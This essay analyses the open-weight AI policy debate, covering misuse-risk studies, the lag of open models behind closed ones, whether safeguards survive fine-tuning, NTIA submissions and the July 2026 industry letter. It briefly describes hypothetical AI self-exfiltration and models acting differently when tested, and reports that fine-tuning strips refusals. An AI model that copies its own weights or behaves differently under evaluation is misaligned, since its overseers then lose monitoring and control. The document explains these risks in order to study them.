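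The first verdict is now out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with an open model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which Kimi K3, an open model, attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and the testers gave the model its initial access, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. Even so, an attacker with an open model can now automate much more than in 2024.

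Biology is harder to test, because experimenters can't ask people to make a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best closed models of mid-2025, with some of their safety filters off. After eight weeks, 5.2 percent of the AI group had completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

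Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

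One explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work takes a practical skill that no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, doubt that this fully explains it. They re-examined the conversations and notebooks from the Hong trial for one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces with the right method, so as many as 41 percent of those with a workable plan succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

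The 41 percent figure probably overstates how well the average beginner would do, because people who got the plan right despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis shows that the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak defence anyway, because the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills.

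These studies measure what AI adds to the internet, and none compares an open model with a closed one. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed despite the models' safeguards. If closed models were still that permissive, publishing the weights of an equally capable model would add little to what people can already get from them. As developers of closed models improve their safeguards, each open release adds more. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much extra risk open models will pose compared with closed ones.

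Comparing each new model only with existing ones can also hide a growing danger, since small increases add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If each new open model raised the risk by 5 percent over the one before, ten releases would raise it by 63 percent, although each developer could truthfully report an increase of only 5 percent. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made such a comparison in 2025. It fine-tuned gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available, and released it. Petropoulos and colleagues think the approach sounds sensible but object that it relies on "a moving target".

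Evidence that the marginal risk is low should reassure people who fear private misusers, but it gives people who fear corporations little reason to change their minds, because most of them already want the weights published.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

The *offence–defence balance* describes whether wider access to a capability helps attackers more than defenders. Kapoor and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, warn that this balance can be unstable because models are changing quickly. Their low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

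In software, defenders have an advantage because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, similarly argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. He had used an open model during the July 2026 breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls his argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also disagreed with the industry's July 2026 letter about how much openness helps defenders.

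An experiment with the Firefox web browser supports Papadatos. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users, which gives attackers time to work out from the code what was broken. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 this task. With about $1,000 of computing, the model produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The developers could weaken the attack by delivering fixes sooner, but many organisations are slow to install them.

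Biology differs in at least two ways. The nearest thing to a software fix is a vaccine, which someone has to design, manufacture and give to people one at a time. But an attacker needs physical materials, which gives defenders a chance to stop an attack planned with a model's help. Petropoulos and colleagues, for example, recommend more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening works the same way whether the attacker used an open model, a closed model or a textbook.

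The number of defenders also matters. A closed developer can't vet every organisation with software to protect, but far fewer organisations make vaccines or screen DNA orders. A developer could give only those organisations access to a closed model, which weakens the argument that they need open weights.

Someone who fears private misusers could favor or oppose publishing capable hacking models, depending on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. If it does, that fear is a reason to publish them. Someone who thinks attackers will exploit each new model before hospitals can respond should want publication delayed.

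### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (Britain's AI Security Institute) use similar comparisons for hacking alone. Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

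| What was compared | Source | Estimated lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability, best open model, December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model, December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

The gap was wider two years earlier. *Beyond the Binary* quotes a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

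The recent figures vary partly because they were measured at different times. The best open model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Its lag then grew by a day every day, reaching 93 days by 3 December, and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. All the figures cover only released models.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in what the models can do. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as those open models can handle. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks more than twice as long.

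Each camp wants something different from this gap:

- **Private misusers:** A long gap gives defenders time. AISI describes it as a period in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.
- **Corporations:** A short gap makes it easier for customers to leave a closed developer.
- **Governments:** The best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one on Raschka's measure. A ban on Chinese models would cost American users of open models roughly that much progress, which is less than some opponents of a ban might expect.
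- **The AI itself:** Alexander's reassurance depends on a lead of about six months for closed models. The hacking figures roughly support him, but the lead in general ability is only about half that.

If the gap closes, an open model becomes more useful both to a terrorist and to a company's dissatisfied customers. News that it has closed could therefore make both camps more confident in their existing positions.

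### Whether safeguards can survive modification

Researchers have tried to make a model's refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning, with little success. Casper (2025) said in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that the best techniques for hardening a finished model withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or "maybe a couple hundred at best". A step is one small adjustment to the weights, and a full training run takes many thousands.

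Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, works better. Casper said this had made models about ten times as resistant as earlier methods had. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the most durable defences available and reports that it doesn't harm performance on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a collection of documents. Researchers also don't know exactly which training material produces which abilities.

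Filtering training data is probably more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out specialised material about dangerous viruses without making the model much less useful to most people. But attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge to find a flaw in software, so leaving that knowledge out would also make the model less useful to defenders.

Durability also depends on who modifies the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor, from ordinary users who change nothing to well-resourced groups comparable to a developer. A safeguard that only a skilled team can remove offers little protection against amateurs once one such team publishes a version without it, because even ordinary users can then download that version.

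The framework by Tse and colleagues, co-written with Z.ai, presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Fasano and colleagues had criticised the same release for lacking meaningful safeguards. Both descriptions can be accurate, since testing a model before release doesn't make its refusals harder to remove.

A safeguard that nobody could remove would do a lot to reassure people who fear private misusers. People who fear corporations might like it less, because it would leave the developer with part of the decision about what a model should do. Kapoor and colleagues count users' ability to make that decision themselves as a benefit of open models. People who fear the AI itself also worry about accidental damage. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning with harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

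### How fears and technical beliefs combine

A formula can show how someone's fears and technical beliefs could combine to produce a stance. Let *M* be the harm a person expects from private misusers if a model stays closed, and *C* the harm they expect from concentrated power. Let *u* be the fraction by which releasing the weights would raise *M*, and *r* the fraction by which it would lower *C*.

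If the model stays closed, the expected harm is *M* + *C*. If the developer releases it, the expected harm is *M*(1 + *u*) + *C*(1 − *r*). Release therefore does net harm when *M* × *u* is greater than *C* × *r*.

Take two people who agree that *u* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.3 but fear different actors. All the numbers are invented.

| | Person A | Person B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm from private misusers (*M*) | 10 | 2 |
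| Harm from concentrated power (*C*) | 2 | 10 |
| Harm that release adds (*M* × *u*) | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Harm that release removes (*C* × *r*) | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Stance | Restrict | Release |

Suppose both conclude from new research that open models add much less to misuse than they had thought, and *u* falls to 0.02. For A, release then adds only 0.2 and still removes 0.6, so A now supports release.

Evidence about misuse is much less likely to change B's mind. Even if *u* were 1, so that release doubled the harm from private misusers, release would add 2.0 to B's estimate of total harm and remove 3.0 from it. B switches if *r* falls below 0.04, because release then removes less harm than the 0.4 it adds. Some real participants in the debate have a low *r*. Widder, Whittaker and West, for example, doubt that openness does much to reduce corporate power.

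A and B should therefore care about different research. A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could change A's stance, while B would learn more from a study of whether customers leave closed developers when a good open model appears.

Rearranging the formula separates a person's fears from their technical beliefs. Release does net harm when *M*/*C*, which depends only on fears, is greater than *r*/*u*, which depends only on technical beliefs. *M*/*C* is 5 for A and 0.2 for B, a 25-fold difference. Their shared value of *r*/*u* is 1.5, which lies between the two, so their different fears lead them to opposite conclusions about release.

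If everyone's estimate of *r*/*u* lay between 1 and 3, A would always restrict and B would always release, so knowing their fears would be enough to predict their stances. If estimates ranged from 0.1 to 10, either person could end up on either side. Fears therefore influence stances more than technical estimates do when the fears differ more widely than the estimates.

Few people in this debate put numbers on any of the four quantities, so it is hard to say which estimates vary most. Even a careful trial produced a range of estimates that included both a hindrance and more than a doubling of success, and that trial addressed only part of what determines *u*. Estimates of *r* also vary, for example between Howard and Whittaker.

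### Why the two are hard to separate

The formula has separate symbols for fears and technical beliefs, but people often mix the two in conversation. Someone who says "amateurs are dangerous" may mean that many amateurs want to do harm, which is about *M*. They may also mean that AI will soon make amateurs competent, which is mostly about *u*.

The two meanings can produce the same stance. A person with *M* = 10 and *u* = 0.2 expects release to add 2.0 units of harm. So does a person with *M* = 1 and *u* = 2, who thinks amateurs do almost no harm today but would do three times as much with an open model. An observer who knows only that both fear amateurs and want restrictions can't tell them apart. But the second person's stance depends much more on a technical belief, so describing it as a fear would overstate the role of the actor assumption.

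The fear of corporations involves a similar belief. Howard thinks power comes from exclusive possession of a model, and this view raises both his *C* and his *r*.

Fears can also influence technical estimates when the evidence is uncertain, as CSET suggests. The evidence on marginal risk is uncertain enough to allow this. People worried about terrorists can cite the beginners who did four times as well on a computer, while those worried about monopolies can cite the beginners who did no better in a laboratory.

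Even a formal risk assessment starts with an assumption about the actor. The first step in Kapoor and colleagues' method is to name the attackers and their resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes profiling possible attackers before a developer releases a model. The choice of attacker matters because a model may help a beginner a lot but add nothing for a government laboratory. Two analysts who assume different attackers can therefore test the same model and honestly report different values of *u*.

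Researchers could separate fears from technical beliefs by asking people how much harm they expect from each actor if no new open models appear, and then how much a release would change that harm. They could also show people new evidence and see who changes their stance. The formula predicts that good news about misuse would change the stance of people like A much more often than that of people like B.

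### What the formula leaves out

A developer can publish a closed model later but can't take back an open one, which gives it a reason to wait. The formula leaves this out because it treats release as a one-time choice made with current information. Suppose *M* and *C* are both 5, *r* is 0.3, and *u* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Releasing now would remove 1.5 units of harm and add 1.5 on average, so releasing and withholding look equally good. If the developer first runs tests that reveal *u*, it can release only when *u* is 0.1. Half the time, it releases and reduces net harm by 1.0 unit, for an average gain of 0.5, minus whatever is lost by waiting.

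Someone who fears corporations could reply that the effects of waiting may be irreversible too. If Howard is right that insiders' lead keeps growing, a year's delay could let a company gain power that no later release would take away.

The formula also covers only two actors. Governments would need more than one term, because the same weights may help a rival state and protect a dissident. The AI itself would need another, and people disagree about how large that term should be. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, whereas Mowshowitz would probably give it a large value. The formula omits benefits such as cheaper services and easier research, which for many people are the main reason to publish a model.

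Finally, *u* and *r* depend on what other developers have already released. If an equally capable open model is available, another one gives attackers little extra help and does little to weaken the closed companies further. Both numbers are close to zero, so A and B have much less to argue about than when a developer is considering publishing a model much more capable than any other open one.

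## What submissions to the US government show

In February 2024 the NTIA asked the public what the US government should do about open weights. President Biden had ordered the consultation the previous October. Many of the organisations that replied gave reasons for their recommendations, so a reader can compare how closely each organisation's stance matches the actor it feared and how closely it matches its main technical claim.

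### What the NTIA asked, and who answered

NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, had nine main questions, or 52 counting sub-questions. They ranged from how to define "open" to whether hosting sites should carry models that fail safety standards. Commenters had until 27 March, and Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that this was too little time.

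The NTIA's questions made some fears easier to express than others. The agency asked how "state or non-state actors" could use open weights to create security risks, grouping hostile governments with lone criminals. It also asked about competition, mainly as it affects innovation and markets, but not about an AI escaping human control. Biden's order had given that as one of three examples of what could make a model dangerous, but the NTIA left out the examples when it quoted the order's definition. Commenters could raise other matters, but anyone who feared the AI itself had to say so under a question about something else.

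NTIA (2024) counted 332 comments. The political economist Susan Aaronson removed the duplicates and sorted the remaining 326 by type of respondent, as Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, describes:

| Type of respondent | Comments | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks and research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
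| Trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

Most commenters supported openness, though many also listed risks. Their comments are poor evidence of what Americans in general thought. Aaronson found that most respondents had a direct stake in the issue, for example as engineers or artists, and that very few wrote as consumers. A third of the individuals were anonymous, which makes it hard to tell why they held their views.

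Her categories describe who wrote each comment but not whom the writer feared. Two think tanks in the same category could fear different actors, such as a terrorist and Google, so her totals can't show whether people's fears predict their stances.

### What the NTIA concluded

NTIA published its conclusions in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The agency considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them while preparing to act, and it chose to monitor. It thought the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, including on how quickly open models match closed ones, and restrict access if the risks grew.

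The NTIA acknowledged that waiting for evidence poses a problem, because proof that a model is dangerous enough to restrict might come only after its weights are public.

Aaronson mainly complains that the NTIA "barely referred" to the comments. She tried to interview the staff responsible, but they cancelled. However, the NTIA wrote that it had based its findings "in large part" on public feedback, and its endnotes cite at least a dozen comments by name. It also did more outreach than Aaronson could find evidence of. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI's responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024) mentions a listening session that agency staff held with non-profits that February. Her claim that the agency never showed how the comments had affected its recommendations is better supported. The conclusions show that the NTIA had read OpenAI's submission, but not how many people had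 agreed with OpenAI.

### How to compare the submissions

The following comparison covers twelve submissions, chosen to include different stances and types of organisation. It is an illustration, and far too small to settle anything. Each submission gets a code for its stance and two others:

- **Actor:** whoever the submission treats as the most important source of serious harm. If it names nobody, the code is "none named", even if the organisation has expressed a fear elsewhere.
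- **Technical claim:** the claim about how models, attacks or restrictions work that does most to support the recommendation.

In this comparison, "misusers" includes both criminals and hostile governments, because some commenters feared them for much the same reason. The definition used so far covers only private misusers, but the broader one fits how the NTIA asked the question.

### Five submissions that sought limits

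MIRI (2024) thought misuse was the main danger from the models of the time, but it focused mostly on future AI systems. It worried about *self-exfiltration*, in which an AI copies its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor it. Large developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but if the weights were public, smaller or more careless groups would be running the same model. MIRI's main technical claim was that nobody could reliably rule out dangerous capabilities, even by testing a finished model. Users may later find ways to make the model more capable, and it may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. MIRI wanted developers to release weights only when confident that this wouldn't cause significant harm, and it wanted the government to be able to prevent releases.

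The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) focuses on people who might make biological weapons, including governments. The center accepted that current language models gave such people little help, but argued that this was a poor guide to later models. It also doubted that a developer could keep a dangerous ability out of an open model. The makers of Evo, a model that designs DNA and proteins, had excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data. Less than a month after they published the weights, someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center wanted the government to prepare narrow export controls on the weights of the most dangerous biological models, but not to impose them yet.

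OpenAI (2024), which sold access to closed models, gave the example of state-backed hackers. With Microsoft's help, it had caught several such groups using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it said this would have been impossible if the groups had run the models on their own hardware. Its main technical claim was that users can remove an open model's safeguards. It proposed that developers test models before release, whether open or closed, and reduce any high risk they found, but only for models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It said tests of open-weight models should include fine-tuning the model as an attacker might, which OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

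The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) summarises the advocacy group's two recommendations. The government should keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, and it should get better at predicting when highly capable AI might arrive. The summary does not identify a dangerous actor. The second recommendation implies that current forecasts are inadequate.

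The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wanted the government to set risk categories and thresholds, with safety measures that depend on evaluation results. This assumes that evaluations can identify risky models. But according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the danger the group stresses is that overly restrictive policies would concentrate the market.

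### Seven that did not

The Open Source Initiative's list summarises 31 submissions, including two from organisations that feared corporations and sought no limits on open models. The Open Technology Institute, part of the Washington think tank New America, wanted the government to help open models flourish to offset the concentration of power in a few companies with closed models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz distrusted general claims that open models are especially risky, particularly when they came from AI companies that wanted protection from competition.

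The other five named no dangerous actor:

- **EleutherAI** argued that restrictions would be costly and do comparatively little good.
- **Databricks**, a data and AI company, thought the benefits of open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks. It wanted developers to be free to publish even the most advanced ones, and thought regulation should apply mainly to whoever puts a model to use.
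- **The Center for Data Innovation**, a think tank, opposed restrictions. Center for Data Innovation (2024) compares them to past attempts to control encryption and predicts that they would be ineffective.
- **Meta** thought open American models served the national interest. Meta (2024) argues that developers around the world could come to build on American technology as their standard.
- **Hugging Face** wanted standards for good practice. Hugging Face (2024) observes that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one.

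| Submission | Actor | Main technical claim | Stance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | The AI itself | Tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities | Release only if confident it is safe |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Misusers | Today's models are a poor guide to later ones | Prepare restrictions, but don't impose them yet |
| OpenAI | Misusers | Users can remove safeguards | Test the costliest models before release |
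| Center for AI Policy | None named | Forecasts of AI progress are inadequate | Restrict high-risk models |
| The Future Society | Corporations | Evaluations can tell which models are risky | Set thresholds and require safety measures |
| Open Technology Institute | Corporations | Open models can offset the power of closed ones | Promote |
| a16z | Corporations | General claims of extra risk are unreliable | Leave alone |
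| EleutherAI | None named | Restrictions would do little good | Leave alone |
| Databricks | None named | The marginal risks are smaller than the benefits | Leave alone |
| Center for Data Innovation | None named | Restrictions would do little good | Leave alone |
| Meta | None named | Developers worldwide can build on open American models | Promote |
| Hugging Face | None named | Comparable open models follow closed ones | Leave alone, with standards for good practice |

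### Counting the matches

The next table groups similar claims together and divides the stances into two, according to whether the organisation sought any limit on open weights.

| | Sought limits | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Actor** | | |
| Misusers | 2 | 0 |
| The AI itself | 1 | 0 |
| Corporations | 1 | 2 |
| None named | 1 | 5 |
| **Technical claim** | | |
| Future or hidden capabilities are hard to predict | 3 | 0 |
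| Users can remove safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluations can tell which models are risky | 1 | 0 |
| Restrictions would do little good | 0 | 2 |
| Extra risk is small or unproven | 0 | 2 |
| Open models spread power or influence | 0 | 2 |
| Comparable open models follow closed ones | 0 | 1 |

Five organisations named an actor that at least one other organisation also named. Four of the five took the expected side, which was limits for those that named misusers and openness for those that named corporations. Technical claims predicted an organisation's side even better, as all nine organisations that shared a main claim with at least one other took the same side as the others that made it.

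Technical claims predicted stance so well largely because of how the claims were coded. The rule selects whichever claim best supports the submission's recommendation, so the claim and the stance should match. There are also seven kinds of claim for only twelve submissions, and almost any characteristic will look like a good predictor if the groups are small enough. A single reader drew up the groups after seeing what the submissions recommended.

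The actor codes have a similar problem. An organisation that wants limits has to explain what the limits would protect people from, which usually means describing someone dangerous, while one that wants open models left alone can talk about their benefits. This may be why five of the seven organisations that sought no limits named no dangerous actor. They may also have had fears they saw no advantage in mentioning.

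The result for actors also depends on how the Johns Hopkins submission is classified, because it wanted the government to prepare restrictions without imposing them. If that counted as seeking no limits, the two organisations that feared misusers would be on opposite sides, and only three of the five organisations would fit.

### The same technical belief on both sides

MIRI, Johns Hopkins and OpenAI all thought that the models of early 2024 were probably not a catastrophic danger, and many opponents of restriction agreed. The three organisations sought limits because of what they thought later models might do.

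MIRI and Hugging Face also gave similar answers on whether weights comparable to those of closed models would become public. Hugging Face pointed to the open alternatives that had followed each closed model. MIRI gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that had roughly matched GPT-3.5 less than two years after GPT-3.5's release. But MIRI, unlike Hugging Face, wanted limits. It expected weights to spread "especially in the absence of regulation", so it treated their spread as something the government could slow down.

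Another shared belief was that foreigners build on American open models. Meta presented this as an opportunity for the United States. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, Withers (2024) pointed out that leading Chinese laboratories had used the design of Meta's Llama to train models that performed about as well. The NTIA cited this in its discussion of geopolitical risks. Whether a reader sees an opportunity or a risk probably depends on whether they are thinking of allies or rivals.

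These pairs are some evidence that shared technical beliefs don't determine a person's stance. They are weaker evidence that fears determine it, because Hugging Face and Meta named no dangerous actor. Their goals for openness may explain their stances better than any fear.

Some of the technical predictions have since proved wrong. MIRI's example suggested that open models would lag closed ones by about two years, and Withers thought rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. By 2026 it was a few months. If organisations base their stances on technical beliefs, one that had relied on a long lag should have changed its recommendation as the lag shrank.

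### Submissions that fit badly

The Future Society is the clearest exception to the pattern for actors. It worried about market concentration, which would normally suggest support for openness, but it also proposed thresholds and safety measures, probably because it feared misuse too. The NTIA cites the same submission on fake pornographic images of real people, which users had made with versions of an open image model. Someone who fears both companies and misusers could reasonably want rules that apply only to the riskiest models, so that smaller developers can keep working with the rest.

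EleutherAI's fears of uncontrollable AI and of corporate control, described earlier, don't appear in the summary of its submission. According to the summary, EleutherAI argues that openness helps people study a model and check whether it is safe for a particular use. Coding EleutherAI from its wider record would add a second organisation that feared the AI itself, on the opposite side from MIRI, and would weaken the link between actor and stance.

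MIRI's position was also less restrictive than its place in the table suggests. It saw outside researchers' need to study models as an important reason to make *current* ones more open. For more capable future models, it wanted the government to arrange limited access for researchers instead. Its later draft treaty against large training runs is much more drastic, though MIRI's main fear is the same. Some of that change may reflect the NTIA's question, which was about publishing weights, not whether to train the models.

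### The limits of the sample

All twelve submissions came from organisations, although individuals wrote about three quarters of the comments. The selection deliberately included several organisations that wanted limits, so the five-to-seven split doesn't show how common each stance was. The codes for the Future Society, the Open Technology Institute, a16z, EleutherAI and Databricks rest on summaries by the Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for openness and picked the submissions it found compelling. Those summaries may have left out worries about misuse. A second reader who coded each actor without seeing the recommendation might well disagree with some entries.

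Organisations also write submissions to persuade a particular government. OpenAI's story about hackers and a16z's warning about companies avoiding competition each suited the firm's own commercial interests, though either could be sincere. An organisation may emphasise the danger it expects officials to care about most. The question about "state or non-state actors" gave every respondent a reason to discuss misuse, even if they privately feared something else.

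A second consultation could help to detect this. The twelve codes cover only the 2024 round, but in 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and respondents included the Center for AI Policy. If an organisation warned one administration about terrorists and the next about China, while asking both for the same policy, it probably chose the threat to suit its audience.

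## The dispute of July 2026, changes of stance and commercial interest

The NTIA submissions show what organisations told one agency on one occasion. In July 2026 much of the American AI industry had to decide within a few days whether to sign a letter about open weights, and some companies that did not sign at first signed later. OpenAI and Meta have also changed their positions over longer periods. Each change of position can be compared with changes in whom the company feared, what it believed about the technology, and how it made money.

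### From Kimi K3 to Amodei's reply

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Three days after the unveiling, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price, and Fortune (2026) wrote that Kimi K3 unsettled investors.

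Reports soon followed that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the New York Times' account. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies would persuade the White House and organised a response.

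Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published that response on 24 July in his first post on X. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Mozilla. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon had not signed. OpenAI had signed by the next day, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported, and Google joined over the same weekend.

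On Monday 27 July Moonshot published K3's weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply to the letter. Amazon signed the letter within about a day of his reply, which left Anthropic as the only leading American developer of closed models that had not signed.

The number of signatories depends on the date. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* gives 77 in late July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later, undated copy of the letter, lists about 270.

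The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. According to Axios, the administration's August framework for reviewing models before release states that it does not restrict open models after release. The letter may have helped, but officials had dropped similar plans in 2025 without one. They also had a diplomatic reason to wait, because President Xi was due to visit in September.

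### Whom the two texts fear

The letter's signatories worry mainly that relying on a small number of closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". This can cause harm without anyone being malicious, because a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and a customer can lose the knowledge it has built up around one company's product. They mention criminals only as attackers whom defenders need good models to resist. The letter doesn't mention China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out, although talk of restricting Chinese models prompted it.

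Their main technical claim is that wide access helps defenders, because more people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. They want the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

In the reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei explicitly ranks his fears, which few people in this debate do. He worries most that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and might use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. His second concern is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems.

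He calls openness irrelevant to his first concern. He suggests the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry. He proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation. Both measures would apply whether or not a model had open weights.

Openness does matter to his second concern, because a developer can't easily monitor or safeguard an open model and can't withdraw it. But he thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't reach the terrorists and criminals he fears, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

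He also rejects the letter's claim about defenders and thinks it "at least as likely" that the opposite is true. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

Amodei's position does not fit easily with the claim that people's fears predict their stances. He opposes a ban on Chinese open models, which some American officials wanted, even though he fears the Chinese government most. His second fear and his doubt about a technical question explain what he does want for open models. The letter fits the claim better, since people who fear dependence on a few companies usually support open weights. But it also relies on the belief that openness helps defenders, so its signatories' fear and their technical belief both support the same stance.

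The two texts agree on more than the dispute suggested. Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. Both texts call for targeted measures against unlawful distillation. They differ mainly on timing, with the signatories wanting protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and Amodei wanting evidence before a developer publishes anything.

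Amodei's tests could still stop some open releases. Suppose an open model and a closed one contain the same amount of information about dangerous viruses. The closed model passes a biology test because its developer runs a filter that blocks harmful answers, but the open one might fail because anyone can run it without the filter. Amodei says that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he mentions research on new training methods that may help. If those methods don't work, a test that applies to every model could affect the most capable open models much as a ban would.

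### What each company stands to gain

In Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the journalists suggest another predictor, which is how a company makes money.

**Nvidia** sells the chips that models run on, so it gains from almost any new model. Open models are particularly good for Nvidia because, as Tom's Hardware explains, many different companies run them on their own machines or in regional data centres and have no in-house chips to use instead. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less. Nvidia also has some interest in closed models, because it agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, according to Briefly's *Amazon, Nvidia open their wallets to lock in OpenAI orders*.

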